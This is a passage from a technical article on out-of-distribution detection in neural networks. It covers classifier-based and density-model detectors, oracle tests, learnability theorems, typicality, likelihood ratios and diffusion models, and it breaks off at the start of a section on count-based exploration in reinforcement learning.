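A poor Mahalanobis score can mean that the embeddings lack the necessary information or that the distance uses it badly. The plot of cats and dogs shows only two dimensions, so it can't establish which explanation is right. Li and colleagues separate the two with an oracle test. They compute embeddings for familiar images and for images from one unfamiliar collection, then train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. This classifier is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. It can't be used as a general detector because it needs labelled examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. Its AUROC on embeddings held back from its training indicates how well a detector could do with those features. If the oracle's AUROC is 0.90, they count the remaining 0.10 as irreducible error, which no detector using the same features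 can remove.

The test covered four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains other classes from the full ImageNet collection; Textures, which contains patterns such as stripes; and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of living things. Even with labelled examples, the oracle could not clearly separate the harder unfamiliar images from the familiar ones.

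"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a detector with curved boundaries could in principle beat a linear oracle. If familiar embeddings formed a ring around unfamiliar ones, no weighted sum could separate them, but the distance from the centre could. The Mahalanobis distance gives curved boundaries of this kind. Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible detector, and in a later comparison of twelve networks it consistently beat the best of six real detectors. The oracle's results may also exaggerate what the features reveal, because image collections differ in camera and style, and a classifier with labels can exploit those differences without recognising any new object. This is less of a concern with ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same larger collection as the familiar ones.

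### Useful features among irrelevant ones

Even when the embeddings contain the necessary information, a detector may fail to use it. Take an embedding of 400 independent, normally distributed features, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on familiar images. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is then

$$d_M^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{400} z_j^2$$

Suppose a detector scores each image by standardizing its 400 features and summing their squares. For familiar images, the score averages 400, with a standard deviation of about 28. If unfamiliar images match familiar ones on 399 features but lie four standard deviations away on the last, their score averages 416. This shift of 16 is small compared with the ordinary spread, so the AUROC is only about 0.65. A detector that used only the last feature would reach about 0.995.

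To find out how much real detectors lose in this way, Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They applied it to familiar and unfamiliar embeddings together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the detector's error then splits into three parts:

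$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{features overlap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{everything else}}$$

Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

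Choosing the directions also requires the unfamiliar images, and the choice does not carry over from one collection to another. With ViT-S/16, the top 32 directions computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. Two established methods, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using familiar data alone. On the transformers, they were little better than the plain Mahalanobis distance and sometimes worse.

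### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on logits have the same problem with overlapping features, because each logit is a weighted sum of features. They are also poor at distinguishing ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard contains three ImageNet classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give, even though the picture is familiar. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet pictures with several correct labels. The AUROC for telling these from ImageNet-OOD pictures was only around 0.6.

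The opposite mistake happened with the striped patterns in Textures. The networks were about as confident on these as on familiar images, so logit-based scores did little better than chance.

The maximum softmax had an average miss rate of 66.5% across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar collections. The maximum logit and two other scores also had average miss rates above 60%. The largest network, a version of DINOv2 called ViT-G/14, still missed between 45% and 56% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, depending on the score.

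The paper includes a similar test on text. BART, a language model, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was 96% accurate on familiar pairs. Logit-based detectors missed at least 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions and more than 80% from a collection based on Wikipedia questions. The missed caption pairs show that the scores don't detect a change of source, but BART may still have judged many of these pairs correctly, because they pose the same task with the same three answers.

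### Attempts to repair the detectors

Li and colleagues tested several proposed remedies. The simplest was to rescale the Mahalanobis and softmax scores and add them, in the hope that one would detect unfamiliar images that the other missed. The sum improved detection of Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was similarly inconsistent. If the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, both parts of a combined score become less reliable.

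Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The network sees extra images from outside its classes and learns to spread its probability evenly over the known labels for them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $u$ gives every class the same probability, which is 10% each for CIFAR-10. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 in this experiment. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered the network's accuracy on familiar images. On known classes in a changed style or with added noise, accuracy fell by more than 10%. The network had learned to make uncertain predictions for a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise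 have classified correctly.

An ensemble can separate ambiguity from disagreement. Suppose one network gives an image a 99% probability of being a car, and another gives it a 99% probability of being a truck. The average is 50:50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, although each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The other 0.92 bits come from disagreement. If both networks had given 50:50, the total would still be 1 bit, but none of it would come from disagreement. In general,

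$$\underbrace{H\big(\text{average prediction}\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of each network's } H}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Scoring by disagreement helps with the cluttered desk, because the networks can all make similarly uncertain predictions about it, but it misses the dog if they have all learned similar features and confidently label it a truck. The paper's evidence that this kind of uncertainty becomes less useful with more data comes from a narrower test, which kept ResNet-18's features fixed and estimated uncertainty only in a new final layer for airplanes, dogs and trucks. The decline may be slower in a full ensemble, whose members also learn different features. Ensembles improved detection in the *probly* benchmark and for the most distant classes in Lang and colleagues' work on species.

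Another remedy is to add a class for images that belong to none of the others. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, similarly finds that detectors trained with labelled unfamiliar data tend to do better than others, but need complete and relevant data to work well.

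Larger networks and more training data helped more generally, though slowly. The oracle's irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% for ViT-G/14, which was trained on internet-scale image data. The best real detector also did much worse than the oracle, and choosing the right directions for the Mahalanobis distance would have closed much of the gap. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, detection with the maximum softmax generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet. Above about 75% accuracy, the relationship weakened, and on ImageNet-OOD the network's training data mattered more.

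### Detecting a change or coping with it

Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether an alarm is the right response. A hospital that buys a new scanner probably wants correct diagnoses from the new images rather than an alarm on each one. Engineers design networks so that changes in position or style have little effect on predictions, and using those predictions to detect such changes works against that design.

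If the aim is to detect new classes, they suggest an "anything else" class where engineers can collect representative examples, and consider broad pretraining useful more generally. They advise caution with ensembles when familiar data is plentiful. In the longer term, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different source. Writing $p$ for the familiar source's density, $q$ for the unfamiliar source's and $\pi$ for the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives

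$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

Familiar data can help estimate only $p$, which is what a density model tries to do. Because $q$ and $\pi$ remain unknown, this recommendation depends on the same missing information as the oracle. Any practical method has to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs.

### Benchmark results as a defence

Defenders of classifier-based detectors can point to their results. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared eleven detectors, including their own, ClaFR. It analyses the weights of the classifier's last layer to find the directions in the embedding that matter most for the known classes, then measures how much of an image's embedding lies along them. It needs no training data. These are the AUROCs of five of the detectors on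 ResNet-50, with ImageNet as the familiar data:

| Detector | iNaturalist | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.938 | 0.849 | 0.623 |
| Maximum logit | 0.930 | 0.884 | 0.699 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.952 | 0.859 | 0.614 |
| ViM | 0.846 | 0.927 | 0.767 |
| ClaFR | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.784 |

An AUROC of 0.95 is hard to reconcile with the claim that these detectors measure entirely the wrong thing. On iNaturalist and Textures, unusual features are evidently a good sign of an unfamiliar source. ClaFR had a miss rate of 72% on ImageNet-O, which is harder by design because its images were chosen to fool a ResNet-50. The ranking of detectors also depends on the network. On the smaller MobileNet, ClaFR's AUROC on ImageNet-O fell to 0.687, while another detector, SSD, reached 0.804.

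The CIFAR results in the same paper show the limits of this defence more clearly. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, all eleven detectors had AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. With CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar, none exceeded 0.76, and maximum softmax, the oldest baseline, came close to the best with 0.748. By 2026 the best detectors had improved greatly on distant classes, but Rozumnyi and colleagues' results show that they still did worse on closely related ones.

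A poor score may also result from a flawed benchmark. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector for scanned documents whose AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. The benchmark treated memos as unfamiliar, but they were in both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached an AUROC of 0.911.

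Correcting the benchmark did not close the gap Li and colleagues found between detection with and without labels. On one class of newsgroup posts, about Macintosh hardware, a linear classifier with labels scored 0.882, while detectors without labels scored between 0.51 and 0.60. Across 19 corrected settings with text, documents and images, the labelled classifier scored from 0.87 to 1.00, and no unlabelled detector matched it. These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher. They are similar to Li and colleagues' result but do not replicate it, because the labelled classifier used 77 measurements of how the network reacted when parts of it were switched off, whereas Li and colleagues' oracle used the embeddings directly.

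### Predicting failure instead of unfamiliarity

Another defence of measuring label uncertainty is that users often care more about whether the classifier will get an image wrong than about where the image came from. On that view, a warning on the cluttered desk is useful because the classifier may pick the wrong object, and a familiar class in an unusual style needs no warning if the classifier still recognises it. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering uses such as autonomous driving and medical imaging, lists failure identification as a promising research direction.

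This defence works for ambiguous images and changes of style but not for new classes. A classifier mislabels every image from a new class, so a score meant to predict failure would also have to flag the dog that the network confidently labels a truck. If the dog has the same features and logits as an ordinary truck, no score based on them can flag it.

Broad pretraining is a better answer because it changes the features themselves. Learning thousands of other classes pushes a network to distinguish dogs from cats, even if its final task has labels only for cats. Li and colleagues agree that this helps, but their results also show how it can make a detector look better than it is. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the full collection of about 21,000 classes, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, with almost no change in accuracy on the familiar classes. ImageNet-OOD's images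 come from that same collection, so the networks had already learned from the "unfamiliar" classes. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well they would detect objects missing from both stages of training.

### What familiar data alone can guarantee

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied what any algorithm could achieve if it trains only on familiar data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible for its class of detectors as the training set grows. The algorithm must do this for every familiar and unfamiliar source considered, however common unfamiliar inputs are.

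When the familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap, it can be impossible to determine from familiar images alone which images a detector should flag. Suppose one kind of image makes up 20% of the familiar source and 50% of the unfamiliar one, while all other images are easy to separate. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting the shared kind causes errors on 5% of all inputs and flagging it causes errors on 18%, so the detector should accept it. If 90% are unfamiliar, accepting it causes errors on 45% and flagging it on 2%, so the detector should flag it. Collecting more images from the familiar source doesn't help determine what share of inputs are unfamiliar.

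Under their theorem, when the familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap, detection cannot be learned if the set of available detectors includes one that makes no errors on familiar inputs and another that makes no errors on unfamiliar ones. When there is only one familiar class, a detector that accepts every input and one that flags every input meet this condition. Therefore, no algorithm can succeed across all possible pairs of sources unless all its available detectors flag the same inputs.

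Fang and colleagues prove that, even when the familiar and unfamiliar sources don't overlap, detection is not learnable across all such sources under three conditions. The conditions are that every input can be flagged by some detector in the class, that there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept, and that the class has limited flexibility. Limited flexibility means that, beyond some number of points, the class can't sort them into two groups in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have this property. It is usually enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but in detection the unfamiliar source may occupy any region that the familiar one leaves empty, including narrow gaps.

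For fully connected networks and sources that don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible 32-by-32 colour images. The second condition can also be demanding. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a single familiar class, and under mild conditions, detection is learnable only if the set of detectors contains almost every possible way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

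If the number of possible familiar sources is finite and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, one detector can come close to the lowest possible error both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar source allowed. Detection is also learnable, with a suitable class of detectors, when a minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. With such a gap and some further conditions, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds given enough data, which is consistent with the high scores on house numbers and Textures. Fang and colleagues also extend the impossibility results to AUROC and conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting.

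Li and colleagues hold that detection is not fundamentally difficult, since dogs plainly differ from cats. These theorems need not contradict that view, because images that are distinct as pixels can have overlapping embeddings. A detector that receives only the embeddings then faces the overlap problem, even though someone looking at the pictures would not.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. Fang and colleagues' definition requires one rate of improvement that holds for every case. If the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible for new classes that closely resemble, and may overlap with, familiar ones.

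## Probability models that score unseen pictures above their training pictures

A density model avoids one weakness of classifiers because it has to model everything in its training images, not only what separates one class from another. It assigns every possible input a probability or, for continuous measurements, a probability density, which is probability per unit of volume. Training adjusts the model to give the training examples high values. The natural way to detect unfamiliar inputs, which Bishop proposed in 1994, is to flag any input whose density falls below a threshold.

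By 2018 neural networks could fit such models to photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether the detector worked. Their main model, Glow, is a normalizing flow, which turns an image into a vector of random noise through a series of reversible steps. It computes the image's density exactly from the density of the noise and how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image.

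They trained Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs, then scored the house numbers of SVHN, which have the same size. They reported the results in bits per dimension:

$$\text{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for both collections. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
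|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The unfamiliar images had the higher density in both cases. Summed over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap between the house numbers and the new CIFAR-10 photographs is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density around $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical photograph.

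The whole range of house-number scores was shifted upwards, so a few odd images did not cause this. The gap was there throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models barely changed it. The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and with a variational autoencoder. Glow trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers higher densities than its training images, and Glow trained on ImageNet did the same for house numbers and both CIFAR collections. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density, as it should.

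### Why simple pictures score highly

A single normal distribution shows how this can happen. If a model has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the data also have mean 0 but variance $s^2$, the average log density of the data is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Data with a smaller variance score higher, even if the model was fitted to other data. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, data with a variance of 0.8 score only 0.1 higher per value than the data that the model was fitted to. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference adds up to about 307, which is a factor of $e^{307}$ in density.

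Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar approximation for a version of Glow whose steps stretch space equally everywhere. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less. Summed over all pixels, the variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the photographs. The approximation predicts a higher density for house numbers whatever weights this version of Glow learns. It doesn't cover the ordinary version, but pulling an image's pixels towards grey raised its density there too. Images of one constant colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

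Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the problem more generally to the complexity of the images. In one experiment, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they started with random noise and averaged neighbouring pixels in larger and larger blocks. As the blocks grew, the images became simpler and tended to have higher likelihoods.

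An image's log density is a sum over its pixels, and in many pictures most pixels are background. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the share of black pixels in an image and the log density assigned by a model trained on pictures of clothing. Handwritten digits have a lot of black around them, so they tend to score high. Similarly, the log density of DNA sequences depended heavily on the proportion of letters that were G or C, which many unrelated bacteria share. In both cases, simple statistics of the whole input outweighed the patterns that would identify a shirt or a species.

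### The densest point is not a typical one

Although Glow gave house numbers such high densities, none of the images the researchers sampled from it looked like a house number. High-dimensional distributions routinely have regions of high density that are almost never sampled.

Take $d$ independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is highest at the centre itself. But the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as $r^{d-1}$, and the chance of landing in the shell is proportional to the product of the two:

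$$r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2}$$

This is largest at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$, very close to $\sqrt{d}$. With 3,072 values, the peak is about 55.4 from the centre, and samples' distances from the centre have a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The density at the centre is $e^{1536}$, or about $10^{667}$, times the density at a point at the peak distance, but a sample practically never lands within 50 of the centre. If the values are pixels and the centre is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but every sample looks like static.

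Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Their test takes a batch of $M$ inputs and asks whether the average negative log density is close to the value expected for familiar data:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

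The expected value $H$ is the model's entropy, which they estimated by averaging over the training images. To set $\epsilon$, they drew many random batches from familiar images held back from training and chose a limit that about 99% of these batches met.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all of the ten-image batches. It wrongly flagged about 1% of familiar batches. An ordinary t-test on the log densities did about as well, so most of the benefit probably came from looking for deviations in both directions.

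Batches help because averaging makes a small shift easier to detect. But the insect classifier from the first section would get one unknown specimen among many known ones, not ten unknown specimens together.

Larger batches didn't always make the test reliable. When Glow was trained on ImageNet, the test flagged only 20% of CIFAR-10 batches of ten images and 74% of batches of 25. When the training set was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, it flagged about 20% even with 150 images per batch. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave printed letters almost exactly the same range of densities as the clothing, and the test flagged 1% of the letter batches at every size tried, because no density threshold can separate two groups whose densities match.

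Whether a point is typical also depends on which property is measured. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows this with the same normal distribution. The centre is very unusual when points are judged by their distance from it, but ordinary when they are judged by the average of their coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample. The point whose coordinates are all 1 has a typical distance, exactly $\sqrt{d}$, but its average is about 55 standard deviations from the expected value. The choice of property also matters in later work that applies typicality to the prompts of language models.

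### A perfect density model and a change of scale

A natural response to all this is to build better density models. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show why that may not be enough. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when someone records the same inputs on a different scale. If a reversible function $f$ converts $x$ to $z = f(x)$, then in one dimension

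$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Where $f$ spreads points apart the density falls, and where it squeezes them together the density rises.

Suppose a sensor measures brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, and the readings have density $p_X(x) = 2x$. A reading of 0.1 has a density of 0.2 and a reading of 0.9 has a density of 1.8, so a detector that uses density as its familiarity score would rate the dark reading as less familiar. If the sensor stores $z = x^2$ instead, dividing by $dz/dx = 2x$ gives a new density of $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere, and both readings get the same score. If it stores $z = x^4$, the density becomes $2x/4x^3 = 1/(2x^2)$, which is 50 for the dark reading and about 0.62 for the bright one. The detector would now rate the bright reading as less familiar, even though the sensor has lost no information and all three densities are correct.

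Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any set of scores assigned to inputs, some reversible rescaling makes the density equal to those scores. Rescaling a single coordinate is enough. They also prove that with two or more dimensions, a reversible change can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Testing for typicality doesn't help, because it uses the same densities.

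Image formats result from decisions about sensors, colour and compression that had nothing to do with detecting anomalies, though the paper acknowledges that nobody usually picks a representation to fool a detector. In its example, nearly all of an image's pixels are close to black, a few are white, and a few are one particular shade of dark grey. The near-black pixels are far more numerous than the white ones but are spread over a volume a thousand times larger, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey pixels have a density of 0.0001. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, while a perfect density model would pick out the dark grey ones.

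Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute more of the problem to imperfect models. If no image could be both a house number and a CIFAR-10 photograph, a perfect model of the photographs would give every house number a density of zero, so the high densities must be estimation errors. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the faintest random noise to either collection makes the two overlap. Le Lan and Dinh's theorems show that even a perfect model isn't guaranteed to give unfamiliar images lower densities, but they don't rule out estimation errors as a partial cause of the CIFAR-10 result.

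### Dividing by a second density

The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because a change of scale divides both by the same factor. In the sensor example, compare the readings with a background source that produces all brightnesses equally often. The ratio is $2x/1 = 2x$ on the original scale. After conversion to $x^4$ it is

$$\frac{1/(2x^2)}{1/(4x^3)} = 2x$$

which is the same. Le Lan and Dinh mention that the counts some game-playing agents derive from a density model are independent of scale too.

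Seen this way, a plain density threshold is a ratio with a constant denominator. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that this is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the input space. But uniformly random images look like static, and photos of house numbers do not. Choosing a different denominator means making a better guess about where unfamiliar inputs come from.

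Ren and colleagues made their guess by damaging the training data. They treat an input as a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, such as the black surroundings and the shirt. They train one model on the original data and a second on copies in which they have randomly changed some of the values, usually 10% to 20%. The changes destroy most of the meaningful patterns but leave the general statistics, so the second model learns mainly the background. The score is the difference in log density:

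$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} \approx \log p(x_S) - \log p_0(x_S)$$

The approximation holds if both models describe the background equally well, because those terms then cancel.

Suppose the first model gives a shirt picture a log density of −200 for the background and −100 for the shirt itself, and gives a digit picture −50 for the background and −150 for the digit. The totals are −300 and −200, so the digit looks more familiar. Suppose the second model gives −200 and −160 for the shirt picture, and −50 and −150 for the digit picture. Subtracting the second model's totals from the first's gives log ratios of 60 for the shirt and 0 for the digit, so the shirt now correctly looks more familiar.

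The researchers tested this on images with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and on DNA with a model that predicts each letter from those before it. These are the AUROCs, using the best version of the ratio for each test:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Density alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
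| Known bacteria | Later-discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The DNA test is the most realistic of the three. It used 250-letter pieces of bacterial DNA, with ten classes discovered before 2011 as the familiar data and 60 classes discovered after 2016 as the unfamiliar data. The ratio scored 0.755, better than every other method tried, including an ensemble of 20 classifiers at 0.695, but the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pieces still overlapped a lot. As with bird and insect species, unfamiliar classes were harder to detect when they were closely related to the familiar ones.

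Ren and colleagues also used some unfamiliar data in advance to choose how much of the input to change. This data came from a different collection than the one in the final test, and they found that simulated data could be used instead. Damaged copies may also be a poor substitute for real unfamiliar data. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that detectors trained with such copies fail on certain datasets, and proposes a likelihood ratio that needs only the original model.

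The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues also needs no second network. It compresses the image with an ordinary file compressor and subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the model's figure:

$$S(x) = \text{BPD}(x) - L(x)$$

A higher $S$ means a stranger image. Glow's averages are 2.389 bits per dimension for house numbers and 3.464 for photographs. If the compressor needed 2.5 bits per dimension for a house number and 4.5 for a photograph, the scores would be about −0.1 and −1.0, correctly marking the house number as stranger. The compressor acts as the background model, since a short file corresponds to a high probability under a general-purpose model of images.

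Serrà and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of existing detectors across many datasets and models. But the correction can only remove the effect of complexity. If pictures of a new animal and a known one compress to files of the same size, their ranking still depends only on the density the model assigns them.

### Diffusion models

The problem persists in newer image generators such as diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. It can be used to measure an image's familiarity in two ways. One is the likelihood it estimates for the image. The other is reconstruction error, which is how far the result is from the original after noise is added to the image and the model removes it.

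Diffusion models can also assign higher likelihoods to unseen pictures than to their training pictures. According to *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023), an image's complexity strongly affects its likelihood, especially the parts of the estimate that come from low noise levels. The paper proposes a likelihood ratio corrected for complexity, with results comparable to the best generative detectors of the time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that methods that compute the likelihood exactly have the same limitation, so inexact estimation is not the cause.

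Reconstruction error is useful only if the model rebuilds familiar images better, as NavLab's autoencoder does. Li and colleagues tested reconstruction with the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It often restored noisy pictures from the Textures dataset accurately, though it had not been trained on them. A score based on the model's training loss failed very badly on Textures but did decently on iNaturalist. Perhaps a model can repair a pattern of stripes with only general information about edges and repetition, which it can learn from any large set of photographs.

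Recent detectors use other signals from inside the model. *EigenScore* (2025) uses the covariance of the model's estimate of the clean image, which describes how uncertain that estimate is and in which directions. A diffusion model may rebuild unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better, so *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) adds a measure of how sensitive the model's internal features are, which stays informative when reconstruction error is misleading. The combination needs no further training and raised the average AUROC by about six percentage points over the strongest earlier methods.

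### When a better model is a worse detector

Li and colleagues give an example in which the correct density model is not the best detector. The familiar data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model, with its mean at 0, assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar, and its AUROC is 0.855. As the model's mean moves left, the model fits the familiar data less well, but its AUROC rises towards 0.921, the highest any detector can achieve here.

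The same conflict appeared in real networks. Normalizing flows of several sizes were trained on celebrity faces and tested with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The flows that fitted faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond some point a better fit to faces made detection worse. The result was stranger for the Mahalanobis distance, which amounts to a density model of a classifier's features. Gradually replacing its carefully estimated covariance matrix with a trivial one worsened the fit to familiar images but steadily improved detection of ImageNet-OOD.

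That last result matters for attempts to improve detection by measuring density over features instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 to test whether pixels were the problem. Features leave out much of the irrelevant detail, but a model that fits them well still isn't guaranteed to detect well.

A better fit did help in one scientific application, though the aim there was to predict errors. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) used a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of an input and another model's prediction for it. As training went on, this likelihood correlated more closely with the size of the prediction error, and the correlation was clear after 500 passes through the data.

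Li and colleagues suggest modelling only the differences that matter to the user. For example, a training set might be half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, all equally common within their species. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives every dog breed a probability of 0.05% and every cat breed 5%, so it treats any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat. Someone who wants to detect other animals would do better to model only "dog" and "cat", at 50% each, while someone looking for rare breeds would need the frequency of each breed.

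## A game-playing agent that estimates how often it has seen a screen

A density model can help estimate how many times a game-playing agent has seen a screen, although the density itself can mislead as a familiarity score, as in the house-number example. If the model trains once more on a screen, the probability it gives that screen usually rises. The rise is large if the screen was new and tiny if the model had already trained on thousands like it, so the size of the rise gives an estimate of the count.

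### Why an agent counts its visits

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It has to split its time between actions that have worked well so far and actions it has barely tried. The simplest method is to choose a random action now and then. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classes this as undirected exploration. Directed exploration uses the agent's experience to guide it towards what it has rarely visited. The difference matters most when rewards are far apart. If a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent choosing at random gets it about once in a trillion attempts.

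Visit counts are useful for steering because uncertainty shrinks as one over the square root of the count. If the rewards for an action have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 4 tries has a standard error of 5, and the average of 100 tries has a standard error of 1. A method that Strehl and Littman published in 2008 adds a bonus of the same form to the value of each action:

$$V(x) = \max_a \left[\hat R(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\big] + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right]$$

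Here $\hat R(x,a)$ is the average reward received for action $a$ in state $x$, and $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action there. $V(x')$ is the value of the state that follows, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Each state's value includes the value of the next, so a bonus in a little-visited room also raises the value of the corridor leading to it, and the agent will walk several steps to get there. The bonus fades with repeated visits, and there is a proven limit on how far such an agent falls short of the best possible behaviour.

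A bonus based on exact counts works in a small world where the same states keep coming back. But an Atari 2600 screen has 210 by 160 pixels, and moving a car by one pixel makes it a different screen. Almost every screen therefore has an exact count of zero, so the bonus would be the same nearly everywhere.

### A count from two probabilities

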